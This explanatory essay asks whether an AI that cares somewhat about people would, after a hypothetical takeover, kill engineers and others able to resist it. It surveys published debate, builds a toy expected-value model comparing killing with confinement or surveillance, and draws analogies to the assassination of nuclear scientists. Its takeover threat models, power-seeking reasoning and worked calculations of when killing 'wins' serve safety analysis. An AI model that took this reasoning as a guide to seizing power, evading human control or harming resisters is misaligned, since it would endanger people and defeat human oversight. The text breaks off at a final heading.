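# Would an AI that cares about people kill those who could resist it?

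## What the question asks and what it leaves aside

In a hypothetical AI takeover, AI systems gain effectively all power against the wishes of the people they take it from. Most writing about what would then happen to people assumes that the AI cares nothing for them. A narrower question is whether an AI that does care might still kill people to make its position safe, because they could fight it, switch it off or help build another AI strong enough to challenge it. Developers try to train their systems to care about people, so it matters whether that concern would protect anyone if one of those systems took power.

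In a hypothetical case, an AI wants people to live long and well, and it also wants to fill a good part of the galaxy with scientific research. It controls most power stations, most large data centres and several armies. A few thousand engineers still know how to train an equally capable system, and they have hidden some of the chips they would need. If they build one with different goals, the first AI could lose both its research and its chance to look after anyone.

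The AI could kill the engineers or use restraint, which here means any way of making people harmless without killing them, such as disarming, watching or confining them. But prisoners sometimes escape, and people under watch sometimes outwit their guards. The engineers can work all this out too, and they may hurry to act before the AI does. The AI's concern for people doesn't settle the choice, because each engineer's death counts as a loss, and so does the risk to everything the AI hopes to do for the other eight billion people.

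### Goals, means and misalignment

When researchers say that an AI has a goal, they usually mean that its behaviour steers towards some outcome in many different situations, even when something gets in the way. This does not imply that the system feels anything. "Wants" and "cares" are shorthand of the same kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines capacities such as deception by a system's observable outputs and their effects.

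A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. For someone who studies for an exam only to become a doctor, passing is an instrumental goal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) sets out the thesis of instrumental convergence, which is that certain goals are highly useful as means to a wide range of final goals. Power is the standard example. An AI whose final goal is to cure a disease and an AI whose final goal is to make money on the stock market would both do better if they had more computers and nobody could switch them off.

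People disagree about how well this reasoning predicts the behaviour of real systems. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, directly challenges the appeal to instrumental convergence. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues from practice that pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He says models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the human writing they train on, rather than pursuing one narrow goal, and that later training can teach them how to go about a task as well as what to achieve. He still regards destructive behaviour by powerful AI as a real risk. If he is right about the motivations, a future AI could easily care about people and also have ambitions that have nothing to do with them.

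Even an AI that judges actions only by how well they serve its goals needs a reason to want power. Joe Carlsmith describes some of the conditions in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*. The AI must care enough about some outcome for power to be useful to it. It must also care about outcomes far enough in the future that it would have time to take over and then use the power it gained. An AI that cares about people's lives over the next century meets this second condition, while one that cares only about finishing today's task does not.

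Caring about people could lead an AI to seize power. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, an essay that is generally favorable about the characters of current AIs, lists human welfare among the things today's systems care about that could give them instrumental reasons to seek power. For example, an AI might conclude that it would prevent wars and epidemics better than governments do. An AI might also want power for a different purpose and still care about people.

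Researchers would call the AI misaligned in either case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word for a system that tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Such a tendency can arise by accident. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In another, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct, but didn't make it correct more often. The definition doesn't depend on malice or indifference. An AI that takes control in order to end all wars is still misaligned if its developers intended it to stay under human control.

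*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The AI in the engineers' case may or may not be that capable. A system only somewhat ahead of its opponents could be in the same position, and they would probably be a greater threat to it.

A "kind AI" is one that gives some weight to the welfare of existing people for its own sake, but also has other goals. This definition excludes an AI that keeps people alive only because it needs their labour, and one that would willingly replace everyone now alive with a larger number of happier beings.

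Whether anyone is likely to build such a system is a separate question. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt it. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an AI could pick up several humanlike drives without caring about people in the right way. It might, for instance, preserve a version of humanity edited to suit its own tastes. The engineers' case assumes that the AI does care about people and concerns what would follow from that. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares can still consider the question, though the answer will matter less to them.

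### Killing for security and the other causes of death

An AI takeover could kill people for several reasons, and many arguments about whether AI would "kill everyone" fail to distinguish them. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in September 2025, identifies three. Killing people might help the AI win or keep power. People might die as the AI's industry spreads across the planet, because the AI is not motivated enough to keep them alive. Or the AI might actively want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to death.

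Industrial expansion could kill people in two ways. First, an AI could use the planet, including human bodies, as raw material. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares quotes Yudkowsky's well-known line that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". He adds that the living world holds a lot of energy, and that an AI which enclosed the sun to collect its power would leave the Earth to freeze. Second, expansion could have deadly side effects, such as waste heat and a ruined climate. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares's post, considers the side effects of rapid industrialisation more important and more plausible than the enclosed sun.

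A very small amount of care might be enough to protect people from both of these dangers, because sparing them would take so little time and so few resources. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Exceptions include an unusually impatient AI, which might refuse to wait, and several AIs in an industrial race, which might each fear falling behind.

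Security is a different matter, because an AI that spares the engineers accepts some added chance of losing everything it wants, and that risk can matter far more to it than a month's delay. Greenblatt makes the same distinction. He thinks an extremely small motivation to keep people alive is unlikely to cut these deaths by much, while a large one, among the AI's top priorities, could cut them greatly. So accepting that even slight kindness would save humanity from the AI's factories doesn't settle whether it would save the engineers.

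Films have made familiar the idea of an AI that kills people because it wants to harm them. Greenblatt thinks this motive is unlikely, though not negligible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats "will AI hate humanity?" as the wrong question, since a system may choose dangerous actions simply because they improve its chances of completing a task. An AI could also want to harm people for reasons other than hatred. Amodei imagines one that takes moral ideas to an extreme and decides that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals.

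One can tell these causes apart by asking who would still die if the people could never threaten the AI. Those who stood in the way of its industry and those it condemned on moral grounds would still die. The engineers would live, because a kind AI's only reason to kill them is the danger they pose. The question about the kind AI covers only killings that would not happen if the victims posed no threat.

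Two cases are awkward for this test. Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after a takeover, the most likely reason is a war between powerful AI systems, in which one side must grow fast or seize resources from humans to win. The motive there is security, but the victims die because they are in the way, and would die even if they were harmless. He also mentions that a weak AI might carry out threats to force humans to back down, in which case the dead may be hostages who never posed a danger. A kind AI could be tempted to kill in either case, but both differ from the choice about the engineers, where the AI becomes safer by killing the people it fears.

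Greenblatt's definition of "death" includes an AI changing a person into someone extremely different without their informed consent, for example by rewiring their brain so that they approve of the AI. By this definition, an AI that made the engineers harmless by rewriting their preferences would have killed them, though locking them up would only be restraint.

### Whom the AI might fear, and when

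A resister is anyone who could fight, sabotage or switch off the AI, whether or not they have tried. The definition is deliberately wide. Some resisters are already acting against the AI, such as a pilot on the way to bomb a data centre or a technician cutting its power. Killing them looks much like self-defence, and many human moral codes would permit it if nothing milder worked.

Far more people could resist than are resisting. A soldier who has surrendered could take up arms again, and a plumber could join an underground movement next year. If the AI counted the capacity to resist as a reason to kill, that reason would probably apply to nearly every adult alive.

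Rival builders are people who could help to create another AI strong enough to challenge the first. The engineers are rival builders even if they have never thought of violence and only want an AI that will cure their children. There may be few of them at first, but they can teach others and write down what they know, so killing today's experts might delay a rival AI by only a few years. They also need chips and electricity, which the AI could seize instead of killing them.

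A comment on Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missile launches, sabotage and a competing AI, and that an engineered virus would simplify the rest of its plan. But a virus would not kill only engineers and others who could resist. If an AI has only crude weapons, or can't tell who is dangerous, a reason to kill thousands may become a reason to kill billions, which is a very different choice for an AI that cares about people.

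Timing matters as much as the choice of target. While power is still contested, humans or other AIs could defeat the AI, and any rival project might decide the outcome. The AI's power is secure once it is overwhelming, with a lead so large that humans could not defeat it even if they all tried. Much writing on the subject doesn't clearly separate these two situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, speaks of loss of control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The difference may seem slight to the people affected, but it is large for the AI, because if regaining control is still possible, somebody could do it, and the AI has a reason to stop them.

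The engineers' case falls in the contested stage. Fifty years later, with the AI's machines in every building on Earth, the same few thousand people would be much less of a threat. The AI would still face residual risk, the chance that it loses control even after taking a given security measure. Greenblatt describes a case between the stages, in which an AI has carried out its takeover without gaining full power, is still slightly threatened by humans, and might improve its odds of keeping control by exterminating most of them.

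### Who raised the question

The idea that an AI might kill to remove opposition goes back at least to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one part of the book, describes an AI that pretends to be nice while it prepares in secret, then acts openly, "perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition". In 2019 the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig recast the whole problem as the political one of how intelligent agents who are vulnerable to each other can coexist peacefully.

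Soares's 2023 post focused on the people who had just built one superintelligence. He observed that they could build another, and that killing them looked easier than guarding against whatever they built next. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asked. He was describing an AI wholly indifferent to people. An AI that cared about them somewhat would face the same danger from the engineers, but it would also have a reason not to kill them.

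Christiano answered that killing most humans might well be the easiest way for a weak AI to prevail, because such an AI may find it hard to be sure that living people are no threat. He thought the danger from humans would be negligible for a very powerful AI. The two camps argued for years over the wider question of whether AIs will be slightly "nice", and *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) still treated it as unresolved.

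In his notes, Greenblatt is closer to Christiano. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive, counting all causes, and that a less powerful AI would kill more people for security reasons. A more recent paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), examines the period before an AI becomes superintelligent, when humans fear that it will gain the advantage and the AI expects that they may shut it down. Both sides might then have an incentive to strike first, even if they would rather cooperate.

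## Killing compared with other ways of making people harmless

An AI that fears the engineers has more choices than killing them or leaving them alone. From roughly least to most harmful, it could persuade or pay people, take their weapons and computer chips, monitor them, confine them, kill a chosen few, or kill everyone. It could also combine these, for example by paying most of the engineers and confining those who refuse.

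### Six options in order of harm

Persuasion and payment could reduce people's motive to resist. The AI might convince the engineers that it will look after people, or offer to cure their relatives in exchange for the hidden chips. Payment can make sense even for an AI that doesn't care about people. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and has a single chance to take people's goods. People respond by producing only enough to live on, since the AI can't steal what they haven't made yet. A sufficiently patient AI then pays them in advance to produce more. But the AI in that model is buying zinc, and it can see whether the zinc arrives. The engineers would be promising not to build something in secret, and they could accept the payment and keep the chips without the AI knowing.

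Confiscation removes people's means of resisting but not their motive. It protects best against people whose plans depend on something scarce. Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* quotes Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear arsenal, as saying that the key element of a nuclear weapon is the material and that the rest is "reasonably well-known". Advanced chips may be similar. The research group AI Impacts notes that each step in making them depends on only a few key players, so an AI could seize or close the factories. Confiscation's main weakness is that people may have hidden stocks. American and Israeli strikes hit Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but Salem and Shalev (2026) report in *Before winding down the war* that the fate of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium then became unclear.

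Surveillance can catch plots by people the AI had no reason to suspect, if the watchers are hard to fool. Soares says in a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?* that people would try to subvert the monitoring. A commenter replied that several superintelligent AI police for every human would use little energy compared with human bodies. The two seem to have different stages in mind, since the commenter describes a society in which the AI's robots are already everywhere. An AI still fighting for control may be unable to monitor engineers who keep their chips in a cellar.

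Confinement works even on people who would refuse any bribe. But the AI has to find them first and then guard them. Prisoners can escape, allies can free them, and a prisoner who can talk to visitors can still teach them. If the AI confined a large part of the population, it would also lose most of the work those people do.

Killing a few selected people stops them permanently and requires no guards. But their notes, students and computer chips remain, and the killings warn everyone else who might be targeted.

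Killing everyone, if it worked, would also eliminate resisters the AI had failed to identify and prevent future ones from being born. But it would not stop a rival AI that was already running, and the attempt might leave survivors. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament on existential risk, who said that perhaps the most common argument there against extinction by AI was that killing close to all humans is "incredibly difficult".

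### A simple model of the choice

A simple model, built for this comparison rather than taken from the literature, helps to show how these considerations trade off. Let secure control have the value 1, including everything the AI hopes to do for people, and let losing control have the value 0. The other quantities are shares of that value or probabilities:

- *r* is the residual risk under restraint, meaning the chance that the AI still loses control.
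- *k* is the residual risk after killing.
- *a* is the cost of restraint, in resources, delay and lost help.
- *b* is the cost of killing, counted in the same way but leaving out the AI's concern for the dead.
- *w* is the care weight, or how bad the AI finds the deaths in question.

Restraint is then worth 1 − *r* − *a* to the AI, and killing is worth 1 − *k* − *b* − *w*. Killing wins when

(*r* − *k*) + (*a* − *b*) > *w*

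The first bracket is the safety that killing adds, and the second is whatever resources it saves. If their sum is greater than the care weight, the AI does better by its own values if it kills.

The model assumes that the AI picks the option with the higher expected value, and that the deaths count equally whether or not it keeps control. It also measures care relative to how much the AI has to lose if it loses control. If the AI expected people to do nearly as well under the engineers, it would have less to lose, so the same concern for their lives would give it a larger *w*.

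The table shows the result for three care weights when killing and restraint take the same resources. Killing everyone lowers the risk by 5 percentage points in the middle column, as it might for an AI whose enemies still have armies, and by one in ten billion in the last column, as it might for an AI that has already won.

| Care weight for everyone (*w*) | Killing cuts the risk by 5 percentage points | Killing cuts the risk by one in ten billion |
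|---|---|---|
| One billionth | Kill: the gain is 50 million times *w* | Restrain: *w* is 10 times the gain |
| One thousandth | Kill: the gain is 50 times *w* | Restrain: *w* is 10 million times the gain |
| One tenth | Restrain: *w* is twice the gain | Restrain: *w* is a billion times the gain |

The AI's concern for humanity is a million times greater in the second row than in the first, but its decision does not change in either column. In the middle column, the AI spares people only if its care weight is above one twentieth.

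When the risks are tiny, the difference in resources needed for restraint and killing can decide which the AI chooses. If restraint took a billionth more of the AI's resources than killing, that difference would be ten times the safety gain in the last column, just enough to make the AI with the smallest care weight kill. Christiano, replying to Soares, wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could leave humans alive using much less than a trillionth of its resources, with much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from them. On those figures, a care weight of one billionth would be enough to protect humanity. However, he did not show how he derived the figures or extend them to a weak AI.

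### Killing a chosen few

So far *w* has covered the death of everyone. The AI could instead kill only the engineers, who number a few thousand.

Suppose that *w* is one thousandth for all 8 billion people and that every death counts the same. One life then weighs one thousandth divided by 8 billion, or about 1.25 in ten trillion. If leaving an expert free would add one in a million to the AI's risk, that added risk outweighs the expert's life by a factor of 8 million. The AI would lose about six in ten billion by killing 5,000 such experts, which is less than the barely caring AI in the table's first row would lose by killing all of humanity.

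Raising the care weight *w* to 1 wouldn't save the expert. The AI would then be as unhappy to kill everyone as to lose control altogether, but one life would still weigh only 1.25 in ten billion, and the risk the expert adds would be 8,000 times that. One life weighs so little because the AI's care for everyone is divided among 8 billion people. Other structures of care, such as a flat refusal to kill, can avoid this problem.

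These figures compare killing the expert with leaving them free, but the AI could confine them instead. If confinement removes 99 percent of the danger, the remaining risk is one in a hundred million, so killing the expert could reduce the risk further by at most that much.

Even that small remainder has 80,000 times the weight of the expert's life. Care alone would save the expert only if confinement failed less than about once in 8 million cases. If a month's delay reduced what the AI hopes to gain by a billionth, the AI would accept a delay of only about five minutes to spare the expert's life.

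The risks of killing usually make confinement the better choice. Suppose the expert has a colleague who is just as dangerous but has so far stayed out of the fight. If the chance that the colleague starts to resist is more than one percentage point higher when the AI kills the expert than when it confines them, killing makes the AI less safe. A live prisoner can also say where the chips are, and their friends may hold back for fear of what would happen to the prisoner. The AI can release the prisoner once their knowledge no longer matters.

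States have faced a similar choice with nuclear scientists. *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* (Jordan and Whitlark) describes nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep weapons from an adversary. At the end of the Second World War, Allied and Soviet forces in Germany raced to capture Nazi scientists, partly to use their expertise. Killing seems more common when a state can't capture the scientists. *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (Tobey, 2012) calls assassination attempts "products of desperation", which a state makes when it sees a threat to its existence and has no military or diplomatic options.

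An AI that already controls the engineers' city could arrest them, but if they were working behind a hostile army's lines, it might be able to reach them only with a missile.

### How killing can make the AI less safe

In the model, *k* can be larger than *r*. When it is, killing is the worse option at every care weight, including zero, unless it saves enough in costs to make up for the added risk.

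One reason to avoid killing is that it can provoke more resistance. Jordan and Whitlark conclude that attacks on scientists may delay a nuclear programme but are unlikely to end it. They add that such attacks can turn the dead into martyrs, strengthen public support for the government and lead it to redouble its efforts. Salem and Shalev describe a crowd in northern Iran carrying the coffin of a young nuclear scientist, Mohammad Reza Kia, past banners that hailed him as a martyr.

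It is hard to say how strong this effect is. *Assessing the Effectiveness of High-Profile Targeted Killings in the "War on Terror"* (Carson, 2017) found that the American killings of senior jihadist leaders had mostly negligible effects. This suggests that the killings did little to cripple the movement, but also that killing leaders doesn't always inflame their followers.

A ruler who kills opponents also has more to fear from losing. In a model of non-democratic politics by Egorov and Sonin, repression reduces the threat to a ruler but makes losing power worse, so the ruler puts loyalty above competence and makes worse decisions. Similarly, an AI that had not killed anyone might hope that humans would leave it running under supervision if they won. After a massacre, it could hardly expect that. Losing control would then be worse for the AI, so the same concern for people would weigh less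 against that loss, and the next killing would be easier to justify.

Plans to kill can also fail. Suppose restraint leaves the AI with a 6 percent chance of losing control, and killing everyone would cut that to 1 percent if the attack went well, which is the 5-point gain in the table. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the attack goes so badly that the AI loses control, the total risk from killing is about 11 percent. Even an AI that cared nothing for people would then prefer restraint, if the options were otherwise equally good for it.

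The AI might need some of the people it killed. According to AI Impacts, an AI that killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself, because people run the power stations and replace the parts that break. AI chips last only about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to make new ones is in the heads of engineers who learned it through apprenticeship. An AI could try to learn to do all this before it attacked, but people would be more likely to notice it practising chip manufacture than lying about its goals.

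One reader objected that the piece overlooks partial solutions to these problems, such as stockpiling chips and sparing the workers the AI needs. AI Impacts accepts that better robots would weaken the argument further, but adds that dexterity alone isn't enough for skilled work. A kind AI choosing whom to kill may face a more specific difficulty, because the people who could build a rival know a great deal about data centres and chips, and may be the same people who keep its own hardware running.

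Thompson gives a condition under which a powerful AI would rather keep people working and tax them than take everything they have. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything at once, *s* what it gets in each later period from people who have lost the incentive to produce, and *T* what it gets each period from taxing them. The AI prefers taxation when δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*, where δ, between 0 and 1, is the value it puts on the next period relative to the present one. If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, it will tax people if δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, with a high δ, because it has no natural lifespan.

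Thompson's argument gives the AI a reason to keep people as workers. This version of the model assumes they cannot rebel or build anything dangerous, so it gives no reason to tolerate a worker who can make a rival. The argument also depends on human labour staying useful. Thompson thinks it might, because even an AI that was better at every job could have more valuable uses for its own computing power.

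Killing is also irreversible, while an AI that restrains people today can still kill them next week. It therefore has to compare killing now with waiting a little longer and then deciding. Suppose fifty years of restraint carries 5 percentage points of risk, spread evenly. Each week then adds a risk of about one in fifty thousand. For an AI with a care weight of one thousandth, waiting another week is worth the added risk if there is more than about a 2 percent chance that it will learn in that time that the deaths are unnecessary. But if the engineers are about to finish their rival AI, most of the risk may fall in the coming week, and waiting to find out more would then be too dangerous for the AI.

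### Why a target list tends to grow

The list in the engineers' case starts with a few thousand names and would probably grow, because killing experts doesn't remove everything they know. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, points out that nobody can dismantle knowledge the way they can a centrifuge. She also notes that nuclear programmes rely on tacit knowledge, which scientists gain through experience and can't always write down.

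Part of the appeal of killing experts is that some of their tacit knowledge dies with them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* argues that in a programme as secretive as Iran's, probably only a few people understood how the newest parts were meant to fit together. Their successors would know less and face greater personal danger. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst quoted by Fox News, expected Iran to fill the dead scientists' posts but thought their experience would be hard to replace.

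The replacements for people who are killed may still be good enough. The think tank CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* says that technical knowledge does not go away and that Iran could replace its lost scientists over time. A programme can also prepare for losses. According to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, Fereydoun Abbasi, a former head of Iran's atomic agency, said two months before Israel killed him in June 2025 that the country had spread its nuclear knowledge across teaching and research. Avaz's Bosnian-language article *Iran nakon izraelskih atentata preostale nuklearne naučnike premjestio na sigurne lokacije*, citing *The Telegraph*, reports that Israeli experts say each key scientist has at least one deputy.

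The attacker then has a reason to kill the deputies too. An Israeli security source told Salem and Shalev that the targets included scientists, laboratory staff, libraries, archives and "the ranks that could replace them". Israel was also striking steel plants that might help to rebuild the programme. An academic they interviewed still thought that Iran could theoretically make a rapid effort to build a weapon within one to two years if the war stopped. Podvig had raised the difficulty a year earlier in the Arab News story, when he asked whether those who kill scientists would go on to kill students who study physics.

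A list of people to kill could grow because each killing may create new targets, such as a promoted deputy or a brother who wants revenge. If each killing creates half a new target on average, a list of 5,000 people ends at 10,000. At nine tenths of a target, the list ends at 50,000, and at one or more, it has no end. An AI could slow this growth by seizing the chips that the replacements would need.

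Some people would also be targeted by mistake, because it is difficult to tell from outside who is dangerous. The public record on Kia, for instance, consists of a doctoral candidacy in nuclear engineering and a few research papers. Judging what people intend is even harder. American intelligence agencies found no evidence that Iran was trying to build a weapon, but the attackers treated the ability to build one as enough reason to attack.

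Suppose the AI has a test that finds all 5,000 dangerous engineers and wrongly flags only one harmless person in a thousand. Applied to the whole world, the test would flag about 8 million harmless people, or 1,600 for every engineer. Leaving a flagged person free would add, on average, about six in ten billion to the AI's risk. If *w* is one thousandth and care adds up evenly, that is 5,000 times the weight of a life. The AI would therefore kill everyone flagged if it had no way to confine them and ignored how others would react. But 8 million deaths would be impossible to hide, and the friends and relatives of the dead would far outnumber the engineers.

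## How much care, and what kind, would rule killing out

The AI that would kill 8 million harmless people to get rid of 5,000 engineers still counts every death as a loss, but it compares the total loss with its own prospects. An AI that cared about people differently might set aside a constant share of its resources for them, value them at a fixed amount, or refuse to kill them whatever it stood to gain.

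### A share, a fixed value or a ban

An AI with proportional care spends a constant share of its resources on people, however much it has. When Greenblatt writes of an "extremely small" motivation to keep humans alive, he means a willingness to spend a share between a trillionth and a billionth. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, giving up a billionth of them is as bad for it as a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, so an AI willing to give up that share has a care weight of one billionth. It would build shelters for people before it boiled the oceans, but it wouldn't spare all of humanity if doing so added a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything.

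If each additional galaxy matters less to an AI than the one before, how much it would give people is a poor guide to how much risk it would take for them. It might be almost as satisfied with half of the reachable galaxies as with all of them, so it could give people the other half and still refuse to take a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing everything for their sake. Similarly, a millionaire who would give half her fortune to charity might refuse to take a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying for the same cause.

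An AI with fixed-value care thinks people are worth a definite amount, such as one star, and that amount does not grow with its wealth. A reader of Greenblatt's notes argued in 2025 that slight care would normally take this form. If sparing the Earth meant giving up one galaxy out of a billion, the AI would lose only a tiny share of its resources, but that share would include a hundred billion stars it could use for something it likes better. The reader compared this to buying fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than setting aside 1 percent for apples.

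Greenblatt replied that he would call this a slight preference, and he agreed that vast stakes could outweigh it. But he was predicting care that does not depend on the size of the reachable universe. He said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader thought that proportional care described some human behaviour well but was a bad fit for AI agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Neither offered experimental evidence, so it remains unclear which kind of care training would produce.

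The difference matters because the stakes could be enormous. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at about ten trillion and assumed that each could support 10 billion people. On those figures, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

Suppose an AI wants to fill those stars with people for a billion years, and values each person now alive as much as a million future people. If each life lasts a century, the future the AI wants contains about 10³⁰ lives. Its care weight for all 8 billion living people is then about eight in a thousand trillion, and it would kill everyone to lower its risk by one in a hundred trillion. This AI values each living person far more than a replacement, but that would hardly protect them.

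The reader raised a further difficulty about an AI whose choices are partly random, so that it usually but not always picks what it values more. Such an AI would have to keep choosing to spare the engineers, and a single choice to kill them would be enough. If it chose to spare them with 99.9 percent reliability each week, and each week's choice were independent, it would have only about a 7 percent chance of going fifty years without killing them.

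A ban removes killing from the options the AI compares. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such rules side constraints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, his standard example is the right not to be killed without provocation, which others must respect even when violating it would lead to a better outcome for society.

Obeying a side constraint is different from trying to make killings as rare as possible. Suppose a sheriff could prevent worse violence by punishing an innocent man. He should do so if his goal is to minimise violations of rights, but he may not if rights are constraints, even though more people will suffer. The University of Virginia's *Nozick on Rights* (2019), a set of lecture slides, points out that a constraint still holds when breaking it once would prevent the same person from breaking it many times later.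 The slides also raise the question of why someone who cares about a constraint should not care how often people break it.

Nozick argues that people lead separate lives, and no larger social being gains when one of them suffers for the benefit of others. The Encyclopedia replies that utilitarians don't need to believe in such a being and can hold that it is rational to minimise total harm, whoever suffers it. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, and an AI that thought hard about its own rules might conclude that the ban on killing was a mistake.

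Nozick's rights also cover liberty and property, so his theory would forbid the AI to seize power, confine the engineers or take their chips. An AI that has seized power but will not kill must therefore follow a much narrower ban, like a coup leader who arrests ministers but won't shoot them. An AI could have that character, but if it ignores rights to liberty and property, people have some reason to doubt that it will keep the rule against killing.

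The ban would also need to handle accidents. If the AI posted a robot guard beside every person on Earth, and each guard had a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing that person by mistake, about 8,000 people would die every year. An AI that refused all such risks could hardly restrain anyone. A workable ban would probably cover only deliberate killing and leave the AI to weigh accidental deaths in some other way.

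The table applies each structure to killing everyone in the two situations used earlier, again assuming that killing and restraint take the same resources.

| Structure of care | Killing cuts the risk by 5 percentage points | Killing cuts the risk by one in ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, one billionth | Kill | Restrain |
| Proportional, one tenth | Restrain | Restrain |
| Fixed value, each living person worth a million future ones | Kill | Kill |
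| Ban on deliberate killing | Restrain | Restrain |

### What slight care could prevent

Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive while an AI's factories spread would take less than a billionth of its resources, so even an AI that barely cares about people might do it. If sparing people during the takeover raises the AI's risk of losing by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is at least 50 million times larger.

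In what he calls low-effort notes, Greenblatt guesses there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that a misaligned AI that took over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. He puts the chance that such a motivation would not be enough to prevent deaths from the AI's expansion, for reasons such as impatience, at about 20 percent. That leaves a roughly 70 percent chance that the AI would have at least a small motivation and that it would be enough to prevent those deaths. He puts the chance of a large motivation, which he defines as more than one thousandth, at perhaps 30 percent.

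The 85 percent includes AIs that would keep people alive only as part of a trade. Greenblatt takes seriously the idea that aliens, or other distant civilisations, might care about human survival and offer the AI something in return for it. When a reader asked how much of his estimate depended on such trades, he said maybe 60 percent, with the rest coming from intrinsic care. Elsewhere in the discussion he put the chance that the AI would be slightly kind at roughly 50 percent, and only that figure is about anything like a kind AI. A civilisation that traded for humanity's survival might not much mind if the AI killed a few thousand engineers first.

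Greenblatt's threshold for a large motivation is low for a contested takeover. When killing everyone lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, an AI that simply weighs that reduction against its care for people will spare them only if its care weight is above one twentieth, which is 50 times his threshold. So some of the AIs in his 30 percent would still kill.

### Whether useful care is a narrow target

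Yudkowsky and Soares think these estimates are wrong to treat care as something an AI can have more or less of. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they warn against assuming that an AI which acts nicely 95 percent of the time is 95 percent nice. They imagine an AI that has picked up, among millions of other preferences, a slight wish for "free people getting what they want", and devotes a millionth of the universe to it.

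An AI's care for people could go wrong in many ways. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards, so that one person could end humanity by wishing for its destruction. It might decide that nearly all living things count equally as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms. It might digitise everyone's brain and leave the copies to fight over a computer drifting in space. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict any of these outcomes in particular, but they conclude that the right kind of care is a small target and that a rushed attempt to build superintelligence would probably miss it.

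People stay alive in several of their examples, though in a bad future. The engineers have more to fear from errors that make killing look harmless. An AI that thought a stored brain scan was as good as a living person could scan the engineers, kill them and see no loss. An AI that cared about humanity as a species might barely notice 5,000 deaths. These errors are more specific than failing to give people a good future, and an AI might avoid them without understanding human flourishing well.

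Greenblatt's reply to the general argument was that humans give some weight to what other existing intelligent beings want, even though this too might look like a narrow target. He thought an AI was reasonably likely to acquire a small preference of this kind without much effort. One reader objected that he was generalising from a single example, since minds formed under different conditions might want different things. Christiano has argued that the conditions aren't so different in the relevant way, because AI systems learn to imitate humans, who are known to be kind, and developers train them in settings where kindness to humans is rewarded. Soares answered that human kindness is less simple than it looks. He guessed that people who met a young alien civilisation would teach it the meaning of friendship before granting its wishes.

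A more helpful suggestion for the engineers, from a commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, is that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of any being whose welfare matters morally. It would not need to be fond of humans, and it would not want to create them if none existed. It would leave them alone because they were already there, just as it would a race of intelligent octopuses.

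The commenter also explained how this respect might survive as the AI became more capable. An AI with a messy mixture of norms and tastes might design a more single-minded successor, but it would not willingly give that successor goals that violated its norms. This holds only if the first AI has such norms and can pass them on. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect that a humanlike preference would not survive once an AI began to reflect on and modify itself.

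Respect for boundaries would work much like a ban on killing. But an AI that learned this respect from people might also learn the exceptions people make for those they consider dangerous. Another reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined a planet of conscious beings who believe they are morally required to build a machine that will turn everyone, including their children, into paperclips. The reader predicted that a significant faction of future humanity would demand violent intervention. A kind AI could see the engineers similarly, as people about to build something that might kill children who had no say in it.

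### Killing the builders to protect everyone else

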